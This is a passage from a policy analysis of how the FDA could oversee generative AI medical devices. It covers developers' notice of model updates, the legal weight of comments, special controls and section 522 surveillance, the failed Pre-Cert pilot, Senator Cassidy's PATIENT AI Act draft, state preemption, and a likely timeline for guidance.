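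It makes sense to place duties on the model's developer because only the developer knows about an update in advance. The developer can send one notice with little effort, but without that notice every device manufacturer has to discover the change separately. One faulty update could also affect dozens of devices at once, and the developer may be the only company able to see that the problems share a cause.

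Developers could object that they cannot judge which of their changes matter clinically. A slight change in tone might be irrelevant to most customers but important to a mental health app. If developers had to assess every medical use, they might ban medical uses altogether, and patients would lose products that could help them. Developers might also protect themselves by announcing every trivial change, and manufacturers might then stop reading the notices.

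These are strong objections to making developers responsible for clinical safety, but much weaker objections to requiring them to give manufacturers information and time. A developer that knowingly sells its model for use in medical devices could promise to keep a fixed version available for a stated period, give notice before retiring it, and tell manufacturers about serious failures it discovers. The manufacturer would still test whether a change was safe for children, so the developer would not have to decide that. In the overnight case, the manufacturer would have found the new refusals on its own test system, and parents would still have gotten answers from the old version on Tuesday morning.

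## What can the FDA do with the comments, and does it need new law?

The FDA would have no legal duty to make model developers give notice of their updates, or to explain why it had not, even if all 500 comments asked it to. It may also lack the power to require such notice.

### The legal weight of a comment

A comment's legal weight depends on the kind of document it responds to, and a comment on a discussion paper has the least. The FDA describes the paper as a way to seek "early input", and no law requires the agency to reply. The comments stay on the public record, and staff may use or ignore them.

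Draft guidance comes next. Guidance does not bind companies, although most follow it because reviewers do. The FDA's own regulation normally requires it to publish a draft of any important new guidance, invite comments and consider them before it writes the final version, but it does not have to answer each comment. This stage can be slow. MedTech Dive reported that in April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the agency was still looking at comments on the draft guidance for AI-enabled devices it had published 15 months earlier.

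Comments have the most force when the FDA proposes a binding rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. If the FDA proposed that every generative device repeat its benchmark monthly, and a hospital showed that the benchmark missed errors affecting patients with limited English, the FDA would have to respond. But courts normally look at the record for that rule, so a hospital that raised the problem in October 2026 should raise it again in comments on the proposed rule.

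The early comment still has one practical advantage, which is that the agency has not yet committed itself to a design.

### Do the ideas fit existing law?

The FDA left open whether it would need new law, and lawyers disagree about the answer. One law firm concludes on Mondaq (2026) that the approach would need "dramatic changes" to how the agency reviews devices and would "almost certainly require statutory changes as well", but it does not name the provisions Congress would have to change. Lenz thinks the ideas about design, development and testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, while those about control after sale may need new powers.

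AdvaMed saw no need for new FDA powers in January 2025. But its lobbyist Zach Rothstein had earlier said of the agency's previous plans for AI that the FDA would probably need legislation before it issued final guidance, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA’s Artificial Intelligence Guidance May Need Congress*. The two positions are compatible because those plans would have let manufacturers change their algorithms without a new submission each time, and a trade association can want Congress to permit that while seeing no need for new duties.

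Lenz is right about testing before sale. The FDA can already ask for the data it needs, including benchmark results, to decide whether a device is safe and effective or equivalent to its predicate. But if the FDA used guidance to automatically assign devices a route to market based on their position on the risk grid, a manufacturer could argue in court that it had made a binding rule without following the required procedure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposes such automatic assignment on policy grounds.

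### Powers over monitoring and suppliers

The FDA's most useful power over devices already on sale is probably the special control, a requirement it attaches to a type of Class II device. If the first chatbot for assessing chest pain was authorized through the De Novo route, the FDA could require it to pass a specified benchmark, repeat the test after each model change and report missed emergencies. Every later chatbot that used the first as its predicate would have to meet the same controls, with no time limit.

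But special controls apply to one type of device at a time, so the FDA could not use a single order to cover every device that contains generative AI. A product that enters through an older category also takes on that category's controls. UpDoc's insulin calculator, for example, joined the category of drug dose calculators. The FDA has complained that the requirements attached to device classes are not "simple to amend based on new information".

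The FDA can attach conditions to the premarket approval of a high-risk device, such as a study that continues after launch, and can withdraw the approval if the company does not comply. The law also requires the agency to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the effectiveness data it needs before approval. This gives the trade in question 18 some support in statute, but only for effectiveness data and only for devices that go through premarket approval. Few AI devices do, and the FDA has no comparable general power to make a new study a condition of 510(k) clearance.

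The FDA can instead order surveillance under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, including for devices with 510(k) clearance. The device must be in Class II or III and meet one of several criteria. One is that its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, as it would if a chatbot missed heart attacks. Another is that the FDA expects significant use in children, which would cover an antibiotic dosing app.

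But Congress wrote section 522 with slower products in mind. A manufacturer has up to 15 months after an order to begin surveillance, and the FDA generally can't require more than 36 months of it without the manufacturer's agreement. A chatbot with a million conversations a month could have 15 million before surveillance had to begin. The FDA therefore could not safely accept weaker evidence before sale by relying on such an order alone.

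Predetermined change control plans give the FDA another way to get manufacturers to monitor their devices. A manufacturer that wants to change models without a new submission has to ask for a plan, and Congress has allowed the FDA to include performance requirements for the changes. A manufacturer can avoid those requirements by not asking for a plan.

The FDA's power is weakest over a company that supplies a model but sells no device. The legal definition of a device includes "any component, part, or accessory", so a model built into a dosing app might count as a component. However, the FDA's quality regulation exempts companies that make only components, although it encourages them to comply. The agency could propose a rule to narrow that exemption, and would then have to answer the developers' objections.

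Such a rule would be easiest to defend for a developer that sells a version of its model specifically to device makers. It would be much harder to defend for a general-purpose model whose developer intends no medical use, because device law depends heavily on intent. The FDA would therefore probably need an act of Congress to require all foundation model developers to give notice of updates. The master file avoids this problem because it is voluntary, and the FDA can still refuse to authorise a device whose manufacturer cannot show that it controls changes to the model.

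Together, these powers could support more of the discussion paper than the analysis on Mondaq implies. They work best for a new type of device, but leave gaps when a generative product enters through an existing category, when monitoring has to start on the first day, and when the information belongs to a supplier.

### The precertification pilot

The FDA has tried to stretch its powers over software before. In July 2017 it began a pilot of "precertification", which would have shifted part of its review from individual products to the companies that make them. A company would undergo an "excellence appraisal" of how it designed, tested and maintained software. The FDA would then decide whether a product needed review before sale and, if so, give it a shorter one. In return, the company would monitor the product's performance in use.

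In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith criticised the FDA for exceeding its powers with its precertification pilot, according to *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion article in Medtech Insight. The agency responded by tying the pilot to the De Novo route, which it already had authority to use.

This solution created further problems, which the FDA described in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Few of the participants' products suited the De Novo route, and any special controls the FDA wrote for one of those products would also have bound later competitors outside the pilot. The agency could not make participants provide more information than existing law required, and the extra information they volunteered was hard to combine into a consistent method.

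There were only nine participants, partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions.

The FDA concluded that the approach it tested in its Pre-Cert pilot was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It said a new system would need legislation, which could add a route to market without replacing the existing ones. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) noted that at least one expert who had warned the agency about its powers at the start felt vindicated. *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) pointed out that the FDA still had not said what kind of legal framework it wanted.

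Besides the legal obstacle, the FDA faced two problems that the new powers it wanted would not have solved. It had begun its appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. It also found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

The competency-based approach is less of a departure, because the FDA would still examine each finished device. The pilot is a closer precedent for the monitoring half of the discussion paper. If the FDA invited companies to try lighter review in exchange for closer monitoring, it could again get only a handful of volunteers and data it could not compare. The vague appraisals are also a reason to take seriously the Chamber's request for objective criteria before the agency relies on a new framework.

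Change control plans fared better, even though the FDA accepted the first ones in 2020 without explicit authority from Congress. Manufacturers wanted those plans and had little reason to challenge them. They would have more reason to challenge compulsory monitoring, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* (2024).

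### Congress and the states

On 29 October 2026, ten days after the FDA's comment period closed, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would change some of these powers. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, chairs the Senate health committee. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology. It would also create a way to pay for AI tools and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

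The first provision would meet technology companies' request for a clearer division of responsibility between the two agencies. Rolling review could shorten the wait when a manufacturer has to replace a retired model, but it would not by itself make the model's developer announce the retirement. The committee took comments on the draft until 1 December, so the text could change before Cassidy introduces it as a bill.

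In *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom used that consultation to ask Congress for rights that are not the focus of the FDA's paper. It wanted the law to require patients' consent before an autonomous AI service treats them, let them refuse without losing coverage, and give them access to care from a person. The FDA can require a device to carry a warning, but it generally does not regulate how doctors practise or what insurers cover, so these requests belong with Congress or the states.

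A request from Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, would need new law. Its policy director, Luis Gil Abinader, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Under device law, the FDA could act against a chatbot whose design showed a medical purpose, but it could not oversee one without such a purpose, however much harm it did.

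Companies are more worried about having to follow many different rules. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of regulations or a reactionary response to bad actors. Elad Walach, who runs Aidoc, considered guidance specific to generative AI helpful but not critical. Both companies have already found a way to work with the FDA, so smaller firms may need the guidance more.

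FDA guidance would not remove the patchwork of state laws, because it is not binding and so does not normally override them. Federal device law does override some state requirements that differ from federal ones, but the effect depends on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008) and that 510(k) clearance generally does not (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996). Special controls written for a particular type of device would be more likely than guidance to override state rules. A manufacturer that wants one national standard therefore has some reason to welcome binding federal controls.

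When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discusses other countries, it is mainly concerned with competition. In its press release, the FDA also presents the discussion paper as part of its work on "global leadership". Neither position commits anyone to common rules. The Chamber's request to involve standards bodies could do more to align rules across countries, since regulators in several countries could adopt the same international test and a manufacturer would have to run it only once.

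In the 2019 round, drug lobbyists asked for guidance that applied across the FDA's centres so that the centres would not contradict one another, according to Medtech Insight. Without it, a company might have to describe the same model's risks one way to the drug reviewers and another way to the device reviewers.

### When guidance might arrive

Mondaq reported that Rick Abramson told the health news site STAT the FDA was aiming for formal guidance. The agency has given no dates. Its earlier work on AI devices offers a rough comparison.

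| Step | AI devices in general | Generative AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | April 2019 | August 2026 |
| Action plan | January 2021 | None so far |
| Legislation | Change control plans authorised, December 2022 | Senate discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Final guidance on a central topic | Change control plans, December 2024 | None so far |

The FDA took five years and eight months to get from its earlier discussion paper to final guidance on change control plans. At the same pace, the equivalent guidance for generative AI would arrive in April 2032. It could come sooner, because the FDA has already held two advisory meetings on the subject and Congress has already authorised change control plans. The Trump administration also wants faster adoption of AI, but that could lead the agency to loosen requirements instead of explaining them.

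The FDA could start with narrow guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the device centre had listed a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction", though the health department would not say whether it was working on a policy specifically for generative AI in mental health. Guidance on replacing one foundation model with another would be a sensible early choice, because the FDA already has authority over change control plans and manufacturers already have to make these replacements. Broad guidance on the risk grid or on question 18 would have to settle more disputes, including how far the agency's powers go.

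Until then, the first De Novo authorisation of a device whose generated text is the clinical content would be especially important, because its special controls would bind every later product of the same type. The FDA can grant that authorisation without publishing a proposal for comment, so the makers of later products would have to follow controls they had no formal chance to dispute.
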